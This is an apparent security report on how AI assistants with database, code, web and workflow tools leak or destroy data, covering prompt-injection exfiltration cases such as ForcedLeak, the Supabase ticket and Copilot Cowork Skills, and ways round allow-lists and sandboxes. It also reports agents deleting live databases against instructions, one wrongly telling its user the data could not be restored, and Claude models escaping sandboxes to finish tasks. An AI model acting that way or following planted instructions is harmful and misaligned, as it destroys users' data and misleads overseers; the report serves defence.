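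Copilot Studio's customers shared this infrastructure. Tenable tested from several customer accounts and found that no other customer's data was immediately accessible, but it did not determine how much harm an attacker with access to the database could have done.

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF* (2024) dates the first report of the flaw to 21 June 2024 and lists Copilot Studio as affected until 31 July. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it without customers having to do anything. The public record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2024-38206* (2024), lists exploitation as "none".

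The researchers did not need to deceive a model in this demonstration because they built the assistant themselves and chose where it sent requests. The immediate risk was therefore to Microsoft's systems. If the model chooses the address, prompt injection could let people without an account do something similar.

The flaw still appears in newer connectors. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found signs of request forgery in 29, or 7%. Some of those may be false alarms, because the tests could count an unusually slow reply as evidence. After checking results by hand, Padilla reported 68 flaws of all kinds, far fewer than the automated tests had found. Servers that companies run privately for their staff may also be more secure than public ones.

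*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends that networks block an assistant's outbound requests except those to trusted destinations. Networks should also block private addresses and metadata services unless the assistant clearly needs them. Internal administration pages should require a login. The Copilot Studio case shows that software must also recheck the address after every redirect.

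These blocks barely limit an assistant that only reads public websites. But an assistant that looks up stock levels on an internal system needs an exception, and an attacker could then use planted instructions to send requests to that system too.

### Why lists of trusted sites fail

A list of allowed sites also limits how data can leave. In one of Lan and colleagues' tests, 20 of 30 attacks succeeded even after the researchers told the model to ignore commands in webpages. Marking the web text as untrusted made no difference. A list of allowed sites stopped all 30 because the software enforced it whatever the model tried to do. But the researchers' server was not on the list, and a real attacker would look for a way to use a site that was.

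Redirects are one way for web tools to carry data out. OpenAI warns that many legitimate sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a request can start at a trusted site and end at an attacker's. Software that checks only the first address will allow the request. EchoLeak exploited this kind of forwarding.

A trusted site may also let anyone open an account and collect data. Willison has gathered several demonstrations. The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from Google's document site, where anyone can create a form that stores what it receives. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed connections to Anthropic's own file-upload service, so an attacker with an account there could receive the victim's files. The default list of allowed sites in Google's coding tool Antigravity included one designed to log incoming requests. In ForcedLeak, a demonstration against Salesforce, the list of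 allowed sites still contained an expired domain, which the researchers registered.

OpenAI now checks the exact address instead of judging the whole site. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler, which has no access to conversations, has already found it on the public web. The crawler is unlikely to have found an address that a tricked model has just built from private data. If the crawler hasn't found the address, ChatGPT tries another site or warns the user. By March 2026, OpenAI had extended this protection to searches and page visits in Deep Research, the agent that ShadowLeak exploited.

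Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* is by a researcher who reported the image problem to OpenAI in early 2023. It calls the new check a significant improvement but warns that small leaks are still possible and that the check protects only the parts of a product where developers have remembered to use it.

Anthropic did not let Claude make up addresses for its web tool to open, and limited it to those that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used links on fetched pages to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following those links.

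### What the restrictions cost

Anthropic's fix makes research less convenient. If the purchasing manager asks Claude to check a supplier's finances and the supplier's website links to its annual report, the tool can't follow the link. The manager has to paste in the address unless a search returns it.

Turning off automatic images and link previews restricts users less, since they lose only some pictures and can still open links. Willison notes that apps posting to Slack can turn previews off. But the restriction has to cover every place an assistant's output appears. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. Images in those emails could leak data when the user opened the message.

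A short list of allowed sites works well for an assistant with a narrow job, such as fetching exchange rates from one bank, but not for supplier research, where nobody can list every useful site in advance. OpenAI argues that strict lists also produce so many warnings that they lead to approval fatigue. Lan and colleagues similarly object that asking users to approve every request removes much of the benefit of automation and relies on people who usually can't tell whether a request is legitimate.

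A company could instead do its web research with an assistant that has no access to mail or files. An attacker would then have little to steal, but the manager would have to supply any private details the research needed, and the assistant could still leak those.

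## What can go wrong when an assistant works on a database?

Keeping an assistant's web research apart from private data doesn't help when the private data already includes text from strangers. A customer database often holds support tickets, order notes and website form entries alongside phone numbers and contract values. An assistant that answers questions from it reads outsiders' text without opening a webpage or an email.

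### From a question to a query

Most business databases use SQL, a language with separate commands for reading, adding, changing and deleting rows. Suppose a salesperson asks an assistant which customers have not ordered since June. The assistant's software gives the model the question and a list of the database's tables and columns, and the model writes an SQL query to find those customers. The software runs the query through a database account that the company has set up, and the model writes its answer from the resulting rows.

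Simple systems stop after one query. An agent can read the results and then write another query, which helps with harder questions but also lets text planted in a database row influence that next query.

A query may read too much, for example by fetching every salesperson's customers. It may also change or delete data when a salesperson only asked a question. In both cases, the account's permissions limit the damage. The connector itself may also have a flaw that lets other commands through a check meant to allow only reading.

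Parameterised queries, the usual defence against SQL injection, don't solve the problem because they need a command that a programmer has written in advance, and here the model writes the whole command. A company could restrict the model to a set of prepared queries, but *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) argues that developers would then have to predict all the data that future tasks might need.

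### Three accounts and 10,000 customers

In an invented example, a firm keeps records of 10,000 customers in one table, one row per customer, and each of its 50 salespeople looks after 200 customers. The firm could connect the assistant through an administrator account, a read-only account, or an account with row-level rules, which limit the rows the database shows each salesperson.

| Account | Rows the assistant can read | Rows it can delete |
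|---|---|---|
| Administrator | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Read-only | 10,000 | 0 |
| Row-level rules, with writing allowed | 200 | 200 |
| Row-level rules, read-only | 200 | 0 |

The read-only account prevents the model from deleting the table if a planted order note contains an instruction to do so. But it protects no better than the administrator's account against an instruction to copy the table, because the model can still read all 10,000 rows. Row-level rules reduce the possible disclosure to 200 rows, or 2% of the table.

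Those rules work only if the database can identify the salesperson making the request. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Agents Under Attack* about assistants that reach a database through a shared service account with broader rights than the current user's, much as a Copilot Studio agent may use its maker's credentials. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also notes in its security advisory *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) that the most powerful Postgres accounts, such as an administrator's, bypass row-level rules altogether. A firm could write careful rules for all fifty salespeople and still expose 10,000 rows by connecting the assistant through the wrong account.

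Row-level rules can also produce misleading answers. If a salesperson asks for the firm's average order, the database may calculate it from only the 200 customers that salesperson is allowed to see, without warning that it left out the other 9,800. The firm could provide a separate table of company-wide totals, but someone has to decide which totals salespeople may see.

### The 2023 tests

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) tested how well a model could protect a database by itself. They built a mock job-listings site with a chatbot that used LangChain, a toolkit for connecting models to other software. The chatbot's database account could read and change every table.

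The researchers tried seven attacks on GPT-3.5, repeating each one 30 times on a single-query chatbot, an agent, or both. With LangChain's standard instructions, the chatbot deleted a table, changed a user's phone number and listed everyone's details when asked. The researchers then told the model to refuse any command that changed data and to keep users' records private. It refused some crude requests, but the researchers got past both restrictions every time.

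An attacker could manipulate the agent without talking to the chatbot, by putting text in a job listing. When an innocent visitor asked about jobs, that text could make the agent change another user's email address, which might let the attacker take over that account. Every attack worked every time except one, which made the chatbot claim there were no jobs and worked in 60% of attempts on the agent.

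Pedro and colleagues also tested GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and three smaller open models. Five of the seven models could run both kinds of chatbot reliably, and all five were vulnerable. GPT-4 was the most resistant, and the researchers could not reproduce the email-address attack on it.

These models are long out of date, so the success rates say little about current products. The results for defences are still useful because most of them did not depend on the model:

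- Restricting the account to reading stopped every attempt to change or delete records. It did not stop the chatbot from revealing other users' details or repeating a planted false answer.
- Rewriting each query to cover only the current user's records stopped the disclosures and took about 2 milliseconds.
- Loading the user's own data into the context in advance also prevented the disclosures, but this becomes expensive when there is a lot of data.
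- A second model that inspected query results caught both attacks that used planted text. It added about 0.4 seconds, and an attacker might deceive it as well.

Pedro and colleagues favoured rewriting queries partly because they believed that database permissions could apply only to whole tables. But Postgres, the database they used, also supports row-level rules, which restrict queries in much the same way without a separate program.

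### Do newer systems follow access rules?

Researchers who study text-to-SQL, the translation of questions into SQL, usually measure whether the query returns the right answer. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also measured whether the person asking was allowed to have that answer. Its 21,502 test cases covered 53 databases. Each case gave the model a question, the user's job role, and a list of the columns and operations that the role permitted.

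The database should run a query only if the user's role grants every permission the query needs. For example, a sales analyst asks which departments have the highest average sales per employee. The natural query combines sales figures with employee records, but the analyst is allowed to read only the sales figures. The model should refuse or, when the permitted columns are enough to answer a question, write a query that uses only those.

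Many systems that had scored well with unrestricted access did much worse under these rules, especially those built on open-weight models. Some models correctly worked out that the role did not permit a query and then wrote it anyway. Further training and worked examples in the prompt helped only a little.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Fei et al., 2025) observes that text-to-SQL models generally rely on the database's own checks to filter their queries later, and it does not suggest that a model should replace those checks. This division of work is sensible if the company has set up the permissions properly. If the assistant has an administrator account, the database's permission checks won't block a query that the model should never have written.

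An assistant can reveal restricted data even when permissions are set correctly. If a role can't read salaries but can read hourly wages and hours worked, an assistant can multiply £20 by 1,800 hours and report a salary of £36,000. Fei and colleagues leave such inferences out of their test. Wang and colleagues describe a related problem, where several permitted queries together reveal something that no single one would.

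Wang and colleagues tested 14 attack techniques on six data-analysis assistants, including the commercial services Databricks Genie and BigQuery, and report substantial vulnerabilities. Some of the attacks they describe would work on a read-only account and don't involve stealing data. An attacker can plant a file with an instruction to multiply revenue by 1.5, which can lead the assistant to produce an inflated report. An attacker can also make the assistant run very slow queries that tie up the database for other users.

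The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) recommends read-only accounts, access based on the user's role, and masking of sensitive values such as card numbers. Masking can hide a value even in a row the user is allowed to see.

### Graph databases

A graph database stores things and the links between them, such as companies and the directors they share. Microsoft Graph, despite its name, is an interface to Microsoft 365, not a graph database. The assistant queries a graph database in a language such as Cypher instead of SQL, but permissions matter in the same way.

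*Oracle Poisoning* (2026) examined a graph of about 42 million items describing a large body of software. Programmers' assistants queried the graph through MCP, and all the connector's sessions shared one database login, with no separate rights for each user. Anyone who could sign in could therefore change the graph, and false information planted there could mislead other people's assistants.

Model-written graph queries can also be wrong without any attack. In *CypherGuard* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini answered 63% of test questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 72%. Software that checked the queries and returned failed ones to the model for repair raised those figures to 89% and 95%. Most of the remaining errors were queries that ran normally but returned the wrong rows, so a user would see no error message.

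Even when a query is correct, the user's question can disclose sensitive details if it goes to an outside company's model. *Ask Safely* (2025) replaced those details before sending the question and gave the model only the structure of the graph. This method prevented direct leaks of those details and reduced potential indirect leaks by 71%, with accuracy of up to 86.9%. It protects data from the model's provider but does not limit what the resulting query can read.

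### Supabase and the support ticket

In 2025 the security company General Analysis showed that an attacker could steal data through a database connector without any web or mail tool. Willison (2025) describes the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer has connected Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in assistant, to a database hosted by Supabase, and asks the assistant to list the latest support tickets. A customer has planted instructions in one of the tickets. Following them, the assistant reads a private table of access tokens and adds its contents to the ticket as a new message, which the customer can open.

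Any customer could write to the database by filing a ticket, and the assistant could read the whole database because its account was exempt from row-level access rules. An attacker could therefore use a ticket both to give the assistant instructions and to receive the data it read.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes that its connector "bypasses" row-level rules. It says that the database still enforces them, but that the connector may run with higher privileges, as it did here. Both descriptions are accurate, because the rules were working but did not apply to the account that the assistant used. Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

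Supabase had tried scanning query results for dangerous text and adding warnings to them, but acknowledged that these measures reduced the risk without removing it. The connector's read-only mode would have stopped this theft because the assistant could not have written the tokens into the ticket. But an assistant in that mode could still read the tokens, and a second connector could give it another way to send them out.

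Supabase's read-only mode now runs queries through a database account that cannot write, and customers can turn off groups of tools. Supabase recommends read-only mode by default, but customers have to select it in the connector's address.

Supabase's main advice is never to connect an assistant to live data. A programmer can often work with a copy of the database with invented customers, although Supabase acknowledges that many people build directly on their live database. A salesperson asking about overdue orders needs the real records, so the firm has to rely on permissions.

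### ForcedLeak and the web form

Noma, the company behind GitLost, demonstrated an attack called ForcedLeak on Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building AI agents. Companies that use Salesforce can put a form on their websites for people interested in their products, and each entry goes into the company's customer database as a sales lead. Anyone on the internet, customer or not, could therefore use the form to place text where an employee's assistant would read it.

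According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack began when an employee asked Agentforce to process a lead that contained planted instructions. The agent searched the database for sensitive information about leads and sent it out through an image address. Salesforce allowed the request because its list of trusted sites still included the expired domain that Noma had bought. The flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

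*Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) reports that Noma notified Salesforce on 28 July 2025. Salesforce recovered the domain and, on 8 September, began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. Noma published the finding as research on 25 September, and neither The Hacker News nor Martin mentions any victims.

Noma also blamed weak limits on what the agent could query and poor checking of text from the form. The changes Salesforce announced mainly blocked the route by which data left. Even with that route open, if the agent could have read only the lead it was processing, the attacker would have received little more than the text they had typed into the form. But the employee could not then have compared that lead with others, which is a common reason to use such a database.

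### When a read-only setting allows writing

Anthropic's original Postgres connector, released with MCP in November 2024, was supposed to allow only reading. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found that the connector started each query in read-only mode but did not prevent the query from leaving that mode. An attacker could therefore delete tables if the database account had permission to do so.

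A researcher had reported the flaw eight days after the connector's release. Anthropic corrected the source code on 29 May 2025 and archived the project, but the downloadable package still had the flaw. In August, Datadog Security Labs counted 21,000 downloads a week. Zed Industries, which maintained its own version, had released a fix in April, on the day Datadog sent it one.

AWS disclosed two flaws in its Postgres connector in September 2026. In the first, the connector checked each query against an incomplete list of forbidden commands, so an attacker could change data by planting SQL in text that a user submitted. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes the second, more serious flaw, which could let an attacker run commands on the computer hosting the database, even in the connector's default read-only mode. This flaw affected only companies that managed their own Postgres servers and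 had given the connector an account with unusually high privileges. Version 1.1.7 fixed both flaws.

For both flaws, AWS recommends giving the assistant an account with only the privileges it needs, so that the database enforces the limit whatever query it receives. In the table for the invented firm, the read-only row describes an account that has no permission to write. If a connector is labelled "read-only" but uses an administrator account, the first row applies whenever the connector's check fails.

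Even a restricted account would not have solved every problem in Anthropic's connector. Datadog found that the connector reused database connections, so settings left by one user's query could make other users' queries fail. Fixing this required changing the connector.

### Deletions without an attacker

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an application with Replit, an AI programming service. AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reproduces a report that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, the deleted database contained records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

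Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin it could not restore the data, but he recovered it manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

No one had planted instructions for the agent to follow. The deletion was possible because the agent still had permission to delete live data, although it was supposed to change nothing. An attacker would have used the same excess permission. Lemkin's instruction to stop making changes was only text in the model's context. Separate databases with separate accounts would have restricted the agent even if it ignored the instruction.

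Similar accidents have continued. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that in April an agent in Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone watching to intervene. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, though Cyera sells products to prevent such damage.

In July 2026, Antipov reported that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. Opus 5 is among the models that best resist planted instructions, but that resistance does not prevent a model from confusing two databases. If the agent had held only the test database's credentials, the live database would have rejected its commands.

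## What do script, code and workflow tools add to the risk?

A scripting tool runs whatever program the model writes, so the model can use it on files, web services, databases or anything else the computer can reach. A database connector limits the model to databases.

An administrator approving a mail connector might see that it can search messages, read a message and save a draft. The assistant can't use that connector to empty a mailbox because none of these operations deletes anything. A code tool has one operation, running a program, which gives the administrator almost nothing to judge. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* documentation lists calculations, data analysis, file editing and system commands among Claude's uses for the tool.

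One approval also covers many more actions when the tool runs scripts. With an ordinary connector, the model makes separate calls, and the surrounding software can check each one. A forty-line script can open 12,000 files in a loop after the purchasing manager clicks "allow" once, and the manager would have to read the script to know that.

The script's effect depends on where it runs. In an isolated container holding two uploaded spreadsheets, the loop finds only those. On the manager's laptop, it may find every document stored there, along with saved passwords and keys.

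### The layers of a sandbox

A sandbox can limit which files the code opens, which network addresses it contacts, which credentials it holds and how long it runs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes these limits in unusual detail. Willison (2026) welcomed it and complained that makers rarely document their sandboxes well enough for outsiders to know how far to trust them.

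Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, originally ran on the user's computer inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Code there could see only a folder the user had chosen and Claude's own settings folder. Cowork can open a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. This isolation protects the rest of the computer, but a malicious script could still copy what is in the chosen folder.

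Code without a network connection can't download more code or send out what it has read. But many tasks need software libraries from the internet, so toolmakers often allow access to a short list of download sites.

Credentials are safest outside the sandbox. When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the web, its sandbox holds only a limited credential. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, a separate program checks each request before attaching the real GitHub token. For example, it confirms that the agent is changing the right branch of a project. A malicious script could still misuse the permitted branch, but it couldn't steal the token and use it elsewhere.

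**Lifetime.** Claude's chat product gives each session a temporary file system. Ending the session should remove any malicious program, so it can't reach more valuable files added the next day. But memories, shared folders and the saved state of scheduled tasks outlast a session. Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in any of them would load again each time the agent starts.

The sandbox also has to hold when there is no attacker. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape one to finish a task.

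These limits may not cover the rest of the assistant. According to Anthropic's product documentation, the connectors, web fetching and built-in file tools in the Claude Desktop application run outside the virtual machine under separate controls. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* says that turning off the sandbox's network access eliminates the risk of code sending data out, but that connectors can still communicate.

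Isolation also limits the company's security team, whose software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine on an employee's computer. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Claude's code environment and its permitted destinations

In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a leak from Claude's code environment. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* reports that the default setting at the time allowed connections only to a short list of approved sites. Most of these sites supplied software libraries, but the list also included Anthropic's own API.

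In the demonstration, a user asked Claude to analyse a document that contained planted instructions. Claude saved the user's previous conversation to a file and uploaded it to an Anthropic account that Rehberger controlled. An attacker could have taken other data that Claude could reach, in files of up to 30 MB each.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as a model-safety matter outside the scope of its vulnerability programme, then said on 30 October that this had been a mistake. The weakness remained in January 2026, when PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated it in Cowork two days after that product's release. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine in response.

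According to Anthropic's May account, the eventual fix in Cowork was to have software inside the virtual machine accept a request to Anthropic's service only if the request carries that session's own credential. Rehberger had recommended a similar restriction in October, under which the sandbox would let Claude communicate only with the signed-in user's account.

Anthropic concluded that approving a site means approving every function it offers. It also reported that the network filter it had built itself failed, while the isolation software that other developers had hardened over many years held. Claude Code has had similar trouble. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan described two ways around its network restrictions and accused Anthropic of patching a flaw without announcing it.

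### Copilot Cowork and add-on Skills

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent that works with the user's permissions across Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and other connected services. Users can extend it with Skills, which are written instructions for a particular job. A Skill can include up to 20 companion files, some of them scripts. People often find Skills online.

PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* reports a research demonstration with a malicious Skill. The user asked Cowork to check a contract against a proposal, and the Skill produced a genuine report. One of the Skill's scripts also contacted the researchers' server, although the sandbox was supposed to block such connections. The researchers could then send commands and receive the results while the script ran.

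They could reach Outlook messages, SharePoint files, chat history and data from connected plugins. Pressing the stop button did not end the attack, because programs already running in the background kept going. The network block failed, but the damage could spread so far because code inside the sandbox could also use the agent's connections to the user's mail and files. PromptArmor reported the flaw to Microsoft on 24 June 2026, and it had been mitigated by 19 August.

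In an earlier demonstration, instructions planted in a Skill, rather than a malicious script, made Cowork leak links to files through messages it could send its own user without approval. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports success in all five trials, and the researchers confirmed that the attack also worked on Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic reports that single attempts against that model succeed only about 0.1% of the time on one of Gray Swan's tests.

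Five trials of one attack can't overturn the results of a large test, but an assistant is meant to follow the instructions in a Skill, whereas it should treat an email only as information. A model trained to ignore commands in emails may still follow the same commands in a Skill that its user installed.

Administrators have limited oversight of custom Skills, because Cowork loads them from a folder in each user's OneDrive. Cowork has a built-in scanner that checks Skills for risks, but PromptArmor's *Skill Accesses DeepSeek Despite Copilot Cowork Admin Opt Out* found that it gave a perfect score to an email-sorting Skill that called an outside company's model. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such risks, so it has an interest in finding gaps in Microsoft's checks.

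### Workflows that start with no one present

A workflow platform connects a company's systems in a sequence of steps, some of which may use a language model. When an invoice arrives by email, for example, a workflow might use a model to extract the amount, then add it to the accounts database and post a note in Teams. Many workflows start through a webhook, a web address that another system sends a message to when something happens. Others start when someone fills in a public form.

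GitLost showed that a stranger can start such a workflow when no employee is watching. Running a workflow on a schedule can also repeat the damage. PromptArmor points out that the weekly review in its Cowork demonstration is the kind of job people automate, so the poisoned Skill could leak new files every week.

The workflow platform also has to sign in to each system without a user present, so it stores credentials. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in n8n to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the popular platform n8n supports more than 400 integrations. An intruder who takes over a workflow server may get credentials for the mail system, the accounts database and the cloud storage together, without having to deceive a model, whereas taking over one employee's assistant gives the intruder that employee's access.

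### Official advisories on workflow platforms

Two of the most serious n8n flaws of the past year were ordinary software faults of this kind. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) traced one of them to the way webhooks handled incoming data. Nigeria's computer emergency response team, ngCERT (2026), warned that this flaw could expose configuration files and credentials. Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, had two critical flaws in October, described in The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026).

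| Flaw | Account needed? | What an attacker could do | Fixed in | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n8n, CVE-2025-68613 | Yes | Run code with n8n's own privileges | 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0 | Real attacks, listed by CISA in March 2026 |
| n8n, CVE-2026-21858 | No | Read stored secrets and take over the server | 1.121.0 | Public demonstrations by January 2026 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-93680 | No | Bypass security restrictions | 1.13.0 | Not on CISA's list on 30 October 2026 |
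| Langflow, CVE-2026-110186 | No | Run code on the server | 1.13.0 | Not on CISA's list on 30 October 2026 |

Companies that run these platforms on their own servers have to install fixes themselves, and attackers can exploit a flaw before they do. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* reports that the security company Sysdig recorded attempts to exploit an earlier Langflow flaw less than a day after its disclosure in March. Sysdig saw these attempts on decoy servers, so they don't show how many companies were affected. By the end of October, CISA had listed six Langflow flaws as exploited. SC Media's *CISA adds n8n RCE flaw to list of known exploited vulnerabilities* says that CISA gave US federal agencies two weeks to install the fix for the first n8n flaw in the table. The fix had been available since December.

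The repairs have not ended the problem. In February, n8n fixed critical flaws in two of its sandboxes and in several components that start workflows, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *n8n security advisory (AV26-176)* (2026). The agency issued another n8n notice in September. IBM's *Langflow is affected by weaknesses in secret handling and sensitive configuration access* describes flaws in how Langflow protected stored credentials.

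In other cases, the danger came partly from code the model wrote. BugsToday's *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE. The CSV Agent Is the Weapon* (2026) describes a flaw that researchers found in Flowise, another tool for building agents. An outsider could plant text that led the model to write a harmful program. Flowise's check on generated code failed to stop the program, so Flowise would run it on the server. Version 3.1.3 fixed the flaw. BugsToday is a small outlet, but IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in component generation* reports related weaknesses in Langflow's checks on code from its built-in assistant. Only someone with an account could exploit the Langflow weaknesses.

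### The case for letting an assistant write code

If the purchasing manager wants the total of 4,000 invoices, a model that adds them up without a script may skip some or make arithmetic errors. A script adds every row and gives the same result each time. An accountant can also read the script later and notice, for example, that it left out credit notes. A single code tool can also convert files, clean up lists and draw charts, which might otherwise take several connectors, each with its own developer and flaws.

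Most of this work needs very little access. A script that totals the invoices needs a copy of them and a place to run, but not the manager's mailbox, a network connection or a key to the accounts system. Accuracy is therefore a good reason to provide an isolated code tool, but a poor reason to let that tool act on live systems. A script that replaces a connector to a live system, however, does need network access and credentials.

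The benefit for auditing is also smaller than it sounds. Few office workers can judge a script before it runs, and an accountant may not review it until days later. Anthropic found approval fatigue even among programmers using Claude Code, who approved about 93% of permission requests.

Adding a sandbox with no network access by default cut those requests by 84%, so in this case the tighter limit was also more convenient. Anthropic has since added an automatic reviewer that blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands. It misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted, so Anthropic treats it as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

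### Settings that change the balance

The strongest evidence for restricting the environment comes from an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences had little to detect because the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the connection or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

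Both protections work best as defaults. In Claude's code environment, network access starts off for new Enterprise organisations, while individual plans can download software from approved sources. Anthropic's help page gives contradictory defaults for Team plans, so Team owners should check the setting. Without network access, Claude can still build spreadsheets and analyse uploaded data, but it can't install new libraries or fetch live figures.

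Workflows usually need some network access, so their credentials matter more. A workflow that records invoices could have its own account, which can add invoices but can't read payroll or approve payments. The company could then revoke that account without disrupting other workflows. If a job runs only occasionally, a token that expires after each run leaves less for an intruder to find than a permanent key.

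Access to the platform needs the same care, since anyone who can edit a workflow may be able to use its credentials. n8n's *Additional Exploits of Expression Escape Vulnerability Leading to RCE* advises companies that can't update immediately to let only fully trusted users create or edit workflows. The Canadian agency repeats n8n's advice to restrict or disable public webhooks and forms until the update is installed, though this also stops any workflow that depends on them. Until version 1.13, Langflow by default signed users in with full administrative rights and no password, although its code described that setting as suitable only for development.

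## Have attackers breached connectors in practice?

Most of the cases so far were accidents or researchers' demonstrations, though the attacks on n8n were real. Attackers have also breached connectors, and some of the affected companies have explained how. In the best-documented breaches, the attackers targeted the connector's software or the tokens it stored. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they had to deceive a model.

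### Mittwald

In November 2026, Mittwald, a German web host used mainly by web agencies, disclosed that an attacker had exploited a flaw in its MCP server to compromise 56 customer projects. The server let customers' assistants manage their sites through Mittwald's control panel, mStudio.

Marc David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, dates the attack from a report by Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer. The attacker first tested the flaw on the evening of 21 October, when much of the industry was busy with PHP2Shell, a serious vulnerability in the PHP programming language. From 23 October the attacker behaved much like an ordinary customer, but also opened test accounts and tried simple attacks. On 27 October the attacker registered another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later.

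Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on 4 November, traced it to the MCP server and switched the server off. The next day it blocked the projects that showed signs of the attacker, along with all mStudio logins and SSH, a way of controlling a server remotely. It restored the logins and SSH on 7 November. Mittwald says it took eight days to notice the breach because the attacker had disguised the preparations as normal use.

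The attacker had read the session tokens of customers who used the MCP server. Each token gave access to mStudio with that customer's rights. Customers who had never used the server were not affected, and Mittwald found no sign that anyone had published customer data.

KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) reports a second attack on the night before 12 November, this time through a flaw in the company's own website. Mittwald shut down customer logins again but found no evidence that the attackers had accessed its internal systems. On 13 November the MCP server was still offline, and a promised detailed report had not appeared.

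Meyer believes that the attacker used AI tools, because some steps in the logs are only seconds apart when a person would have needed much longer. Alexander Martin (2026) points out in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that Mittwald gave no other evidence and that ordinary scripts are fast too. It is also unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in an open-source MCP library.

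### Why a second login factor did not help

When a customer signs in with a password and a code from a phone, the service checks both and issues a session token. The browser or connector then sends this token with every request, so the customer doesn't have to sign in again. The service only checks that the token is still valid, so a thief who copies it doesn't need the password or the code.

Two-factor login still protects against a stolen password, but it can't protect a session that is already open. An assistant's connector needs access that stays open so that users don't have to enter a code each time the assistant looks something up.

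An MCP server that many customers share stores their tokens in one place, much as a workflow platform does with credentials. At Mittwald, each token also gave access to every project its owner could open. If an agency managed forty client websites from one account, one token would give access to all forty.

KIberblick advises customers of similar services to check whether they can limit a token to certain projects or to read-only access. A read-only token would have stopped the attacker from changing a website, but not from copying passwords stored in its settings.

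Mittwald revoked every token and blocked customers' API keys as a precaution. Revoking a token doesn't undo what someone has already done with it. Someone with a customer's token could have created a new SSH login that kept working afterwards. Mittwald therefore told customers to look for SSH users they had not created and to replace any credentials for outside services stored in their projects.

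### Tokens stolen from suppliers

Even if a company's own systems are secure, attackers can get into them with access tokens stolen from a supplier. In August 2025, intruders stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chatbot from the software company Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce databases, and the intruders used the tokens to export records without needing to interact with the chatbot. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

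The cloud company Vercel lost data in a similar way in 2026, through Context.ai, a supplier it had not hired. Context.ai's assistant built presentations and spreadsheets and could act in a user's other applications. According to Trend Micro, the intrusion began around February, when password-stealing malware infected Context.ai.

In March, Context.ai found and stopped an intruder in its cloud systems and told one customer. The Record reports that Context.ai learned only later, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. The intruder used one of those tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, which the company uses for mail and documents, and from there reached the project settings of some Vercel customers. These settings can include passwords and keys. Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April but did not say how many customers were affected.

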